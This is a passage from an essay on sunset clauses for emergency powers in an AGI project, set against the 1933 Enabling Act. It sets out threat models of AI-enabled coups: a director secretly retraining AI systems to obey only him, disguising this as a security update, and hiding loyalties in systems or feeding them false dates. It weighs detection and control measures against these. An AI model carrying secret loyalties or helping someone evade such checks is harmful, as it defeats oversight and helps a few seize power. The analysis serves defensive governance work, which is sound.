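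The better protection is to restrict what the holder can do during the first term, when he has the most support. In the third case, the director's most useful early move would be to retrain the project's AI systems to obey him alone, which Article 4 forbids from the first day. The ban needs a way to detect breaches, because he could disguise the retraining as an ordinary security update. During an emergency, staff should need the panel's approval before installing any change to those systems, even if this slows some repairs.

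### A date everyone can see

When the director loses on day 50, the people he still depends on have to decide whether to obey him. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), by the political scientist Barry Weingast, models this kind of decision. A ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. If both resist an abuse, he has to back down. If only one does, it suffers for resisting and the abuse succeeds anyway. Each group therefore resists only when it expects the other to, and that expectation is hard to form when people disagree about what counts as an abuse. Weingast argues that a constitution can help by setting limits clear enough that everyone recognises the same violations.

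An expiry date is about as clear as a limit can be. Suppose the director needs ten people, among them engineers, a chip supplier, the manager of a power company and a bank official. Anyone who refuses alone loses a job or a contract and is replaced, but if five refuse together, the data centres stop. Before day 50 the ten could keep disagreeing about how dangerous the hackers were. Once the council publishes "9 votes, 11 needed", they all learn at the same time that the vote fell short, and each knows that the others know it. An employee who is frightened of the director can also point to the published number, not just her own opinion.

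The Reichstag's vote had the opposite effect, because it gave opponents nothing clear to point to. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda chief, wrote in his diary the next day, "Now we are also constitutionally the masters of the Reich." In 1947 a regional parliament's committee asked former deputies about their votes, and Morsey prints their answers. Fritz Ulrich, a Social Democrat, thought that defeating the bill would not have changed Hitler's hold on power, but would have made the violence more open and visible to the world. His colleague Erich Roßmann thought that none of them would have left the building alive. Both may be right, and their answers show how much danger the first people to refuse can face.

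Germany also got a clear signal, but it came too late to matter. On 10 May 1943 Hitler extended his own powers without the vote that had accompanied every earlier extension. By then the people who might have resisted together were dead, in exile, in prison or dependent on him. A broken deadline is most useful as a warning soon after an emergency power begins, while other institutions still work and people remember its terms.

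AI could change whose refusal can stop a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They note that even dictators now rely on other people, since armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. AI could remove that need by giving leaders a workforce loyal only to them, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. In Weingast's terms, the ruler would no longer need the support of either group.

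Davidson and colleagues want projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. These measures would make coordinated refusal more realistic. If the project's own systems stayed loyal to a director who had lost the vote, a government with comparable systems from another company could still investigate him and defend itself. Sharing adds risk in an emergency that began with a theft, because thieves could also steal from each new party with access.

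The AI systems might also refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build AI agents that refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for order them to. Deciding whether an order is lawful is often hard, but an expiry rule makes one part of the decision simple. Before acting on an emergency order, the system would check the date and whether enough council members had signed the latest renewal.

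The director could cheat by feeding the system a false date or forging the signatures. Each council member could prevent forgery by signing with a cryptographic key that the project doesn't hold, and an outside body could sign the date the same way. He could still retrain the system, so the proposal depends on the panel catching him. A system that follows the law could also still support tyranny. An AI trained to respect formal law in 1933 would have accepted the Enabling Act, since the Reichstag had passed it with more than the required majority, and might have found nothing wrong with extending it until May 1943. A system in an AGI project would have to check both how the voting body had voted and whether it was still the one the charter created.

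### Politics or law?

Vermeule, who doubted that frightened legislators would ever pass Ackerman's rule, goes further in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), written with the law professor Eric Posner. In the summary given by Mortenson (2014) in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, they argue that legal rules can always bend to fit what a president wants, that only politics restrains him, and that legal claims are moves in a bargaining game. Posner and Vermeule accept that power will keep moving to the executive but think tyranny unlikely. On this view, the exact numbers in a renewal clause hardly matter, because a director with strong support would find a way round them and one without it would have to leave office anyway.

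Their theory draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who argued that whoever decides when an emergency exists holds the real power in a state. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party, and within days of the Enabling Act he described it as a provisional constitution for the new Germany. The theory could still be right despite his career, and the Act's later history supports much of it, since the expiry dates didn't limit Hitler once he controlled everyone who could enforce them.

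Mortenson replies that law affects what officials do when enough people care about it, and that enough people in the United States do. He relies on case studies by Jack Goldsmith, another law professor, in which legal limits on national security policy held even when presidents and their supporters wanted something else. The American expiry dates of 2026 fit this fairly well, since Trump let his 150-day tariff end on time. But the facts also fit the reply Posner and Vermeule could make, that breaking the limit would have hurt him politically and that he had another tariff ready.

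The two sides partly agree, since Mortenson accepts that law has no force unless people in power care about it. He also thinks that publicly arguing that law is empty could help to make it so. If he is right, the force of a sunset clause depends on whether the AGI project's staff, suppliers and government will treat a lost vote as a reason to stop cooperating. They are more likely to do so if the clause is short and public and has been followed before. Regular drills, in which the council lets a practice emergency lapse and the staff shut the work down, would probably help more than another article in the charter.

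Hitler's own behaviour counts slightly against the sceptics. He didn't need the Reichstag in 1937, and his officials told him so, but he still wanted its vote for appearances. German History in Documents and Images' *Adolf Hitler at the Lectern in the Kroll Opera House* describes the surviving Reichstag as serving mainly to project an air of legitimacy. If even Hitler valued legal cover, an independent council that refuses to give it denies the holder something of value, though perhaps not much.

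### Once the project needs nobody

In the third case, the director might still need chips and electricity on day 50. Forethought suggests that other countries could keep a government's AGI project in check by threatening war, or by withholding components needed to make chips, until it shared its model weights. But the project would grow stronger every week they waited. Allied governments could agree in advance to stop shipping these components if the director keeps the authority for more than 72 hours after losing a vote. Their officials would then have to check a date rather than judge how close the project is to world domination. This threat would be harder to make against a consortium that includes the whole chip supply chain, so its members would have to build the same trigger into their own agreement.

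If the project already has a decisive strategic advantage, the director would accept a lost vote only by choice, so none of this works unless the AI systems themselves enforce the rule. Forethought expects that the obvious design would give the project's governing board final authority over its AI, and warns that systems built to obey a chief executive would probably lead to autocracy. If the systems instead stopped carrying out emergency orders when the council's signatures ran out, a lost vote would end the director's advantage as well as his authority. This would work only if engineers had built the systems that way before the emergency, nobody had hidden another loyalty in them, and the director could not retrain them in time. Nobody can yet verify all of that for a system much more capable than its builders. A project that cannot verify it should give the council the means to cut off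 the computing power, and hold each renewal vote while a cutoff would still stop the director.
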